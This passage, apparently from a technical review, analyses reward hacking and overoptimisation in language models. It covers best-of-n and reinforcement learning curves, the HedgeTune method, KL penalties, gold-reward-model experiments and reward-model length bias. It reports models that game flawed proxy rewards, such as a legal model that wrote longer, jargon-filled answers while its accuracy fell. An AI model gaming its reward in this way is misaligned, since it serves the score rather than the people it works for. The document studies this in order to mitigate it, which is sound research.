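| Monotonic improvement | u | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Reward hacking | 90u⁸(1 − u) | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Reward grokking | (u − 0.6)² | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
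| Immediate decline | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Only reward hacking in their sense, a rise followed by a fall, is an inverted U. They call the setting at the peak the *hacking threshold*.

The fall has been compared to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The highest proxy score likewise tends to be an overestimate. But overestimation doesn't by itself lower the target, since it also occurs with thin-tailed noise that does no harm. The target falls only if outputs near the top of the proxy scale are worse on average than outputs a little further down.

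Khalaf and colleagues also call the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of selection methods, which is too strong even by their own classification. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all the outputs correctly, so selecting on it can't make the target fall.

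Khalaf and colleagues predict which shape will occur from the slope of V at the two ends of the percentile scale. By their test, reward hacking needs a positive slope at u = 0 and a negative slope at u = 1, and if neither slope is positive, decline is immediate. The test fails for 90u⁸(1 − u), whose slope is 0 at u = 0 and −90 at u = 1. It predicts immediate decline, but the expected target more than doubles before it falls. The test also fails for their own illustration, a multiple of u¹²(1 − u), where the expected target under best-of-n peaks at 12 and 13 draws.

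The error is at the lower end. A single draw can come from anywhere in the range, so the slope at the very bottom is a poor guide to whether a second draw will help or harm. That depends on the sign of Cov(V, log u) over all the starting model's outputs. The slope at the top is a good guide when n is very large, as long as it isn't zero.

### Can the curve have more than one peak?

In their main theorem, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the curve has at most one extremum, either a peak or a trough. The theorem holds for every bounded, non-negative target and every selection method that meets two conditions. Harder optimisation must consistently shift probability towards higher proxy scores, and the rate at which an output's log-probability changes must rise with its score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. They also state the theorem informally in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

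The theorem is false as stated. Let V be 1 for percentiles from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 0 everywhere else. The chance that the winner falls between a and b is bⁿ − aⁿ, which gives the following:

| n | Expected target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |

The curve rises, falls, rises and falls again. With eight draws, the winner usually lands between the first band and the second. With five hundred, it usually lands in the second band, and with a hundred thousand, above it. Rounding off the bands' sharp edges slightly would barely change these numbers, so the edges don't cause the pattern. More bands closer to the top could add more peaks.

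The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Under the theorem, if a function h(u) is fixed, its average over the winner's percentile changes sign no more often as n grows than h does as u grows. The function in the proof, V(u) · (1/n + log u), isn't fixed because it contains n. Its sign changes at u = e^(−1/n), which moves from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.99 at n = 100. Each of these functions changes sign once, but that doesn't limit how often the average changes sign as n grows.

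A weaker claim does hold for best-of-n. If V(u) has a single hump, the optimisation curve has at most one peak. For any constant c, V − c changes sign at most twice as u grows, and if it changes twice, it goes from negative to positive to negative. For best-of-n, Karlin's theorem also preserves this order, so E[V] − c can't go from positive to negative and back to positive. A curve with two peaks would do that for any c between the trough and the lower peak. This argument needs total positivity of order 3, a stronger condition than the order 2 that Khalaf and colleagues assume, but best-of-n meets it.

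The single hump has to be in V(u), the relation between the target and the proxy percentile. When the proxy is a reward model's score, a hump in the relation between quality and length doesn't guarantee a single hump in V(u), because outputs at the same percentile may be long, short or wrong for unrelated reasons.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the setting where the average target stops rising. For best-of-n, that means solving

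∫ V(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and rounding n to a whole number. For V(u) = 90u⁸(1 − u), the solution is n = √72, or about 8.5.

HedgeTune also tunes two gentler methods. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λU), so λ = 0 gives a random pick and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. It comes very close to the tilted policy. When the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most about 0.007 higher than the tilted policy's at the same expected proxy score. The tilted policy is impractical to sample from because finding the probability of the next word would require adding up the scores of every possible continuation.

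HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe collecting them as a one-time calibration and suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model that would take too much compute to run on every output. But if the judge has the same bias as the proxy, such as favouring long answers, HedgeTune will find the peak of the judge's scores instead of the target's peak.

The calibration sample must also include enough top-scoring outputs. Of 500 scored outputs, about five are in the top 1%, and at n = 100 the winner comes from that group in 63% of cases. So the estimate for n = 100 depends mostly on those five outputs.

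Relying on the false theorem can lead a search to the wrong n. In the two-band example, the equation has solutions near 1.5, 8 and 460, so a search that stopped at the first one it found could return n = 8, the worst choice in the region. Comparing estimates of the target at every n avoids this and takes little extra work, because the same sample provides them all. Apart from this example, Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-n and that standard estimates were numerically unstable there.

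Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach in two settings. In the first, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model scored them. These scores served as the true reward. The proxy was identical except in the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, where the researchers reversed the order so that better summaries got lower proxy scores.

As n increased, the true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-chosen λ in soft best-of-n gave an expected reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. The researchers built the reversal into the proxy themselves, so the experiment shows that HedgeTune can find a peak but not how often real proxies have one. The design also limited the harm, because the summary with the highest proxy score sat right at the threshold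 and so was still better than 80% to 95% of the others.

The second test used proxies whose errors arose naturally during training. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores for 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's pairwise preferences. In some runs they corrupted 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters.

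With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell, and a suitable n, μ or λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Others disagreed with the true reward from the start, so the best setting was λ = 0, which is the original model. In the slides, Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging also helped on the question sets MMLU Pro and GPQA, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The true scores there come from checking answers rather than from another reward model, so these results are the stronger evidence that the method works beyond a simulated target.

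*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) takes a related approach. It combines several language models and reward models, weighted by reliability, and sets the weights using a small set of outputs whose true quality is known. The combination kept improving as the number of samples grew, and it outperformed best-of-n with various reward models.

### Why a learned proxy often has no hump

A reward model's training examples often come from the side of the curve where longer answers are better, so it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the turning point. A reward model could instead give lower scores to answers beyond 300 words, and a system optimised for that score would then stop near that length.

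Among the sample answers of 50 to 250 words, the longer of any two is also the better one. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would rank all these pairs correctly, but it would also score an 800-word answer above a 300-word one.

The strength of people's preferences might give some warning of the turning point. Suppose the odds of choosing the better of two answers are e^d to 1, where d is the difference in quality. People would then choose 150 words over 50 about 98% of the time, but 250 over 150 only 88% of the time. The drop indicates that extra length is helping less, but a curve that only levels off would produce nearly the same percentages. Comparing 300-word answers with 500-word ones would show that quality eventually falls, because people would choose the shorter answer 98% of the time.

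If a model's answers are at most 250 words long at the start, it supplies no comparisons that include longer answers until training has lengthened them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a shift in distribution, in which optimisation changes the outputs that a learned reward has to score.

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model can supply the missing part of the curve. The next round of training then responds to the repaired reward model. Wahi treats this back-and-forth as a separate process from optimisation against a fixed score. Even with the preference for length fixed, the reward model may still be inaccurate about whatever the system changes next.

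### The geometry of the decline

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with a geometric picture of reinforcement learning. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and chooses an action in each. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Every corner corresponds to a policy that makes no random choices.

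Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so any reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and reward increases along that direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the path reaches a side of the polytope. From there, the path can only follow that side in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

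An example with one state and three actions is enough to show this. The proxy gives 1 for action A and 0 for B and C, while the true reward is 3 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. The possible policies form a triangle. The agent starts inside it and follows the steepest path towards more proxy reward, which at first reduces the probabilities of B and C equally.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward if A were worth 4 and B 3 |
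|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| C runs out | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At first, A replaces a mixture of B and C with an average value of 2, and A is worth more than that. Once C has run out, A replaces only B, which is worth more than A, so each further step is a loss. In the last column, A is worth more than B, so moving along the side keeps helping. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 74 degrees in the first case and 46 in the last column. Karwowski and colleagues likewise conclude that a decline is less likely when the angle is small.

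They also prove that, on a path of steepest ascent, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn. The path therefore turns further away from the proxy's direction, so a decline in the goal becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Real training methods follow such a path only approximately.

To see how common declines are, they generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks with up to 512 states. They built the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random one in varying proportions, then increased optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. In the run they show as an illustration, the true reward typically either rose throughout or rose and then fell.

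The 19.3% includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers chose their environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward for a real task would fail. But randomly generated rewards produced declines in small, simple environments, so a decline does not require an intelligent adversary or an elaborately flawed proxy.

They use the same geometry to design an early-stopping method that provably avoids the decline. The method needs an upper limit, θ degrees, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the path currently runs φ degrees from the proxy, the true reward is at most θ + φ degrees from the path. As long as that sum is no more than 90, the next step can't lower the true reward. Since φ only grows along the path, the agent can stop for good the first time the sum exceeds 90.

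In the example, φ is 0 on the first stretch and 30 along the side. With a limit of 74 degrees, the sum along the side is 104, so the agent stops when C runs out, with a true reward of 3.25. This is the highest true reward on its path if B is worth 4. If A is the better action, the same limit still stops the agent at 3.75, before it can reach 4. A looser limit on the angle makes the agent stop earlier, and a limit that is too tight removes the guarantee. Setting the limit requires some knowledge of the true reward, which the proxy doesn't provide.

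### Changes that create a stopping place

Most other ways of making an optimiser stop also need some information about the target, although it isn't always obvious where that information enters.

A cap sets a maximum value for the proxy. In the answer-length example, a cap at 300 words gives the best possible quality, 9, while a cap at 200 or 400 gives 8. Whoever sets the cap therefore has to know roughly where the turning point is, and a single cap can't suit both fast and slow readers. A cap on length also doesn't restrict content, so a model can still fill all 300 words with repetition.

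In best-of-n, one can cap either the number of draws or the score. With V(u) = 90u⁸(1 − u), the best number of draws gives an expected target of 2.65. If one instead draws a very large number of outputs, discards those above the 89th percentile, and keeps the best of the rest, the winner is almost always close to the peak of V(u), and the expected target is about 3.9. Any cap between the 80th and 95th percentiles gives about 3 or more, but a cap at the 99th gives only 0.83, which is worse than a random pick. Capping the score can therefore do better than capping the number of draws, because with fewer draws many winners still fall below the peak and some fall above it. However, capping the score requires knowing where V(u) starts to fall.

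A target band gives full marks anywhere within a range and lower marks outside it. The gradient of the proxy is zero inside the band, so training for the proxy stops there on its own. In the example, a band from 250 to 350 words would work well because quality stays between 8.75 and 9 throughout. A band tolerates some uncertainty about the turning point, but the designer must know two limits instead of one. A band also lets training focus on other aims. If the score also includes accuracy, only accuracy affects it within the band, whereas under a cap the system still gains by adding words until it reaches the limit. Any fixed band around 300 words is wrong for a question with a one-word answer, so the designer may have to know how the best length depends on the question.

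A penalty on distance works differently because it depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Suppose a developer maximises E[U] minus β times the KL divergence. As λ increases along the tilted policies, E[U] rises at the rate Var(U) and the KL divergence rises at the rate λ · Var(U). The gain in E[U] equals the added penalty when λ = 1/β, so training stops there. This stopping point does not depend on the target. In the earlier example with three lengths, β = 10 gives an average quality of 6.31, slightly above the starting value of 6.20. The best β is about 2.2, which gives 6.52. With β = 1, the average quality is 6.07, which is worse than not training at all.

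The choice of β therefore has to reflect how far the proxy can be trusted, and distance from the starting point is an imperfect guide to that. Wahi points out that a system can move further and still be scored accurately, while a small move can be enough to exploit a mistake near the starting point. For example, if one output in a hundred exploits a flaw, a model that produces only such outputs has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the original model. A model that always opens with a harmless phrase the original uses once in a million answers has a KL divergence of about 13.8. A penalty strict enough to prevent the first change would also prevent the second.

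Measuring distance by the size of an edit has similar problems. Wahi describes a case in which someone optimised a language model's instructions against an automatic judge. One revision used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, and the share of explanations it passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A limit on the number of edited words might not have prevented this, because a single line of instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably.

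The remaining option is to measure the target during optimisation and stop when it starts to fall. This works without knowing the turning point beforehand, but it requires a measure of the target that is independent of the proxy, and enough measurements to tell a decline from noise. The estimate of the turning point can be rough, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the best-of-n example, anything from 5 to 16 draws gives an expected target within 10% of the maximum.

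## Experiments that optimise language models against a proxy reward

Gao and colleagues measured the target with a gold reward model instead of human ratings, and later experiments have copied this design. The main doubt about these experiments is whether any model's score can stand in for what people want.

### A reward model in place of raters

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

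They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They tracked the gold score throughout but did not use it in the optimisation. The scale sets the starting model's average gold score to 0 and the variance of gold scores to 1. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell.

### Two formulas for the curve

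Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it is β · exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

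The paper gives the coefficients only as points on graphs, so the following best-of-n example uses invented values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15.

| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak, which Khalaf and colleagues would call the hacking threshold, is at 147 draws. An experiment that stopped at 100 would show only a rise, and one that stopped at 1,000 would show what looks very like a plateau. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because they chose it after seeing all the data. They could still fit its coefficients to the early part of each run and check them against the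 later part.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, also invented, the reinforcement learning curve reaches its peak gold score of 0.9 at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version was considerably worse at predicting later results.

These formulas relate the gold score to the distance the policy has moved, not to the proxy score. If the proxy score keeps rising with distance, a gold score that rises and then falls with distance will do the same when plotted against the proxy score. In best-of-n, the proxy score can't fall on average as n increases, because it is the highest of more scores. For both methods, it eventually grew roughly in line with d. Gao and colleagues also plotted gold score directly against proxy score and found the same rise and fall. The two methods looked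 much more alike on that plot, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. The peak is quite sensitive to β. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering β by 10% moves the peak 32% further out and raises it by 19%.

More training data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

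Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance, so it didn't seem to find the proxy's flaws sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models. They also found that a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably raising the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

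Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and found the n with the highest average gold score. As the number of training comparisons M went from 600 to 300,000, that peak score grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between them. Under both forms, each doubling of the data adds little to the peak score. Growth in proportion to √M fits much worse, at 80%.

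Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any policy can gain from comparisons. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. The gain is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This limit stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), because the amount of data then constrains it. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the part of the limit that depends on the data by only 37%.

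This theory explains why the gold score levels off, but not why it declines. In their model, if the proxy gave every answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, any policy's average gold score would equal its average proxy score. Optimising the proxy further might then stop helping, but it could never do harm. A decline therefore requires a proxy that deviates from these expected rewards, as trained reward models generally do. Their fits describe the height of the peak, but not how far the gold score drops after it.

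### Retraining the proxy, or doing without one

Gao and colleagues also estimate the effect of retraining the proxy on new comparisons. They split the distance d equally among k rounds, and assume that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances add up. The gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which makes the peak k times as far away and k times as high. They expect this to fail for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. The harm from overoptimisation shrank from one round to the next, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never removed the problem completely. Going back to the original policy at the start of each round was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far optimisation could go.

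Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the proxy is implicit in the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation in these methods can appear before training has gone through the data once.

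### Worse than the peak, or worse than the start

A model that has passed its peak may still be better than the starting model. In 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a definition of reward hacking that takes this into account. It applies when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the starting model, and optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. In the best-of-n example, the gold score starts to fall after 147 draws, but reward hacking in this sense would require more than 24 million draws.

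Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst result that a given correlation allows. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. If the optimised policy has an average proxy reward of E[U], its gain in true reward is at least

r · E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²),

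where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n with evenly spread proxy scores, E[U] = √3(n − 1)/(n + 1) and χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table uses r = 0.985, the correlation between length and quality in the answer-length sample.

| n | Guaranteed gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1.14 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
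| 200 | about 0 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls as n increases. A proxy with this correlation may not do harm at n = 200, since many true rewards would keep improving. But at every n, some true reward with a correlation of 0.985 would gain no more than the table shows, so a correlation measured on the starting model's outputs can't justify drawing hundreds of answers. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst-case gain. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

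### Proxy points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, plotted the target against the proxies themselves. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One proxy was METEOR, which measures how closely the model's line matches the wording of the line a person wrote. The other was an intent score, which measures how often a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or an instruction.

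They trained for one proxy at a time, with no KL penalty and five random seeds. In both cases, as the proxy increased, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the proxy value at which the score starts to fall the *proxy point*.

With two proxies, the best combination differs from the two separate proxy points, because training for one proxy also changes the other. Suppose quality is −(x − 3)² − (y − 3)², which is highest when both proxies equal 3, and training for x raises y half as fast. Quality then peaks at x = 3.6, because raising x past 3 also brings y closer to 3. If training for y has the same effect on x, y's separate proxy point is also 3.6. Someone who held both proxies at 3.6 would overshoot on both.

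Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the data from all the runs and looked for its highest point. They set their targets at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting policy while requiring each proxy to equal its target. Training automatically raises a proxy's weight while the proxy is below its target and lowers it while the proxy is above. The weight can become negative, so that the model loses reward for raising the proxy further.

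Training with the joint targets produced a higher evaluation score than ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights when the researchers allowed both methods the same number of preliminary runs. The score also held up better when training lasted three times as long. With targets 10% lower, the score rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and with targets 10% higher, it ended up worse. The joint targets also scored higher than the two separate proxy points. A version that only required the proxies to reach their targets did nearly as well. Putting a ceiling on each proxy did less well, probably because training became unstable.

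However, the experiment can't show that such declines are common, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose an evaluation score that would decline. The score averages three measures of word overlap and three of variety and length. In an appendix, they explain that they wanted a score for which Goodhart's law holds with both proxies, and weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment is better evidence that holding a proxy at its turning point works once someone knows where that point is. Finding it takes repeated access to the evaluation score, either over several runs or, in a variant they also tested, during a single run.

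### How far to trust a gold score

Gao and colleagues show what best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

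The gold score goes up, down and up again, so the smooth curves describe averages over many questions, not the result for each one. The table also shows the gold model mistakenly scoring the pothole above a sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The selection at n = 30,000 has the highest gold score in the table, but a person would probably say that the selections had been getting worse since n = 10.

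One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. In the later version of the paper, they conclude that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. That seems plausible, since similar models may well make similar mistakes, and a mistake that both make doesn't lower the gold score. But "lower bound" is a little too strong, because the gold model can also give low scores to unusual answers that people would like.

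Human ratings throughout training would settle much of this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that researchers avoid them because they are expensive and too slow to follow a training run. That study's researchers instead had GPT-4o compare answers from different stages of training, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Such a judge can be a different model from the one that supplied the training labels, but it may still share some of a reward model's preferences.

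The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that too much training can make models wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows a problem. This is useful testimony from practice, but it doesn't show where a turning point lies or how steep the decline is.

### Checkable answers and newer models

Questions with known answers let researchers measure accuracy without a judge. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with a flawed proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 44% and then 33%. After all 476 steps, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

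That is strong evidence of harm, but not of an inverted U, because no measurement shows accuracy rising first. Accuracy may have risen briefly before step 15, or the proxy may have been harmful from the start. The logged KL divergence would have given little warning, since it was still below 0.01 at step 45.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, reports a similar problem with a current open 8-billion-parameter reward model. On one set of varied and complex prompts, the reward rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Training on another set, before any filtering, noticeably damaged its coding. The reward model was meant to improve open-ended answers, which can't be checked automatically. The losses may therefore be in abilities the reward didn't cover, as in the budget models, and the open-ended answers could have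 been improving at the same time.

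## Answer length in reward models and human judgement

The model trained on legal questions wrote longer answers as its accuracy fell, but that doesn't show that length caused the fall. Quality and a reward model's score may also change differently with length, and changes in the score are much easier to measure.

### Training that mostly adds words

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on general questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and helpful dialogue. On the general questions, reinforcement learning against a reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers then grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers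 of similar length. Gains within bins accounted for 27% of the overall gain for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for general questions, 250 for technical ones and 120 for dialogue. This reward is itself an inverted U that peaks at L. The table shows how often judges chose each model's answers over the starting model's, with average lengths in brackets.

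| Task | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Technical questions | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| Dialogue | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers. But that bias can't fully explain the result, because on two of the tasks length-only training produced answers that were shorter than the longest of eight yet did better. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive text, so the model had to lengthen its answers with something more useful.

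The win rate for dialogue answers rose from 50% at 59 tokens, the starting model's average, to 64% at 98 tokens, then fell to 51% at 163 tokens. The longest answers came from a model trained without the penalty, and they may have done badly because the text was worse. In that case, shortening them wouldn't help much.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, also found that longer outputs tended to get higher scores from a reward model trained on people's choices between dialogue responses. Their sample was 4,000 outputs from one language model.

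### A reward that flattens

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward rises linearly with length, as many corrections for length bias assume. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it dipped slightly.

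The curve describes the proxy, not the target, so it isn't evidence that answers are best at 100 tokens. The dip may come from the kind of question that got long answers, as in the earlier example with hard questions. The 100-token figure also comes from one collection of dialogues, and there is no particular reason to expect the same bend in legal memos.

People preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs in that collection. A reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them in 81% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 57% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second being slightly worse than chance.

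### Newer reward models can err the other way

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

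None of the five models passed. The oldest, based on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at ranking the short correct answer above the wrong one, but it often ranked the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, including some near the top of a public leaderboard, were more likely to rank the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

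A simple correlation would have missed the change of direction. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalises length in the mathematics test, but its scores correlate positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. Long answers in the benchmark may meet more of the prompts' requirements, which would raise their scores even if added length alone lowered them. The model may also treat long mathematics answers differently from other long answers.

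In 2023 it was fair to say that reward models prefer long answers, but that is no longer safe to assume. Current reward models can push a language model's answers past the best length or keep them short of it, depending on the reward model.

### What readers prefer

The mathematics test keeps correctness fixed, but a longer solution may still explain more. Fein and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who argue that length bias is more than a spurious correlation and separate a response's desirability from the amount of information it carries. A reward model is right to score a longer answer higher if the extra words tell people more, but not if they are padding.

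*Elaborate or Succinct?* (2026) reports three randomised experiments in which people read a customer's conversation with a shop's or clinic's chatbot, then rated the service from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Short replies | Elaborate replies |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 5.79 | 6.10 |
| 200 | 5.19 | 5.53 |
| 344 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The elaborate version won each time. But each experiment compared only two lengths, so the results are consistent with either a steady preference for length or a curve that flattens or turns down later. The replies were also very short. One was a 15-word request to stay tuned for a restock, and its elaborate version used 27 words and added advice to watch the product page. Readers in a pretest found neither version wordy. These replies are probably well below any turning point, and the longer ones add advice or courtesy as well as words.

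The third experiment also measured, on a seven-point scale, what kind of relationship people wanted with a service provider. Those who scored above about 4.4 wanted care and concern and were more satisfied with elaborate replies, while those who scored below about 3.1 wanted an efficient exchange and were more satisfied with short ones. The average preference therefore depends on the mix of customers, just as the best average length depended on the mix of slow and fast readers. Participants also only imagined being customers, and a real customer with a deadline may have less patience.

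### Delay as another surface cue

People may take several features of a chatbot's answer as signs of effort, including its length and the delay before it starts. A designer can change the delay without changing the text.

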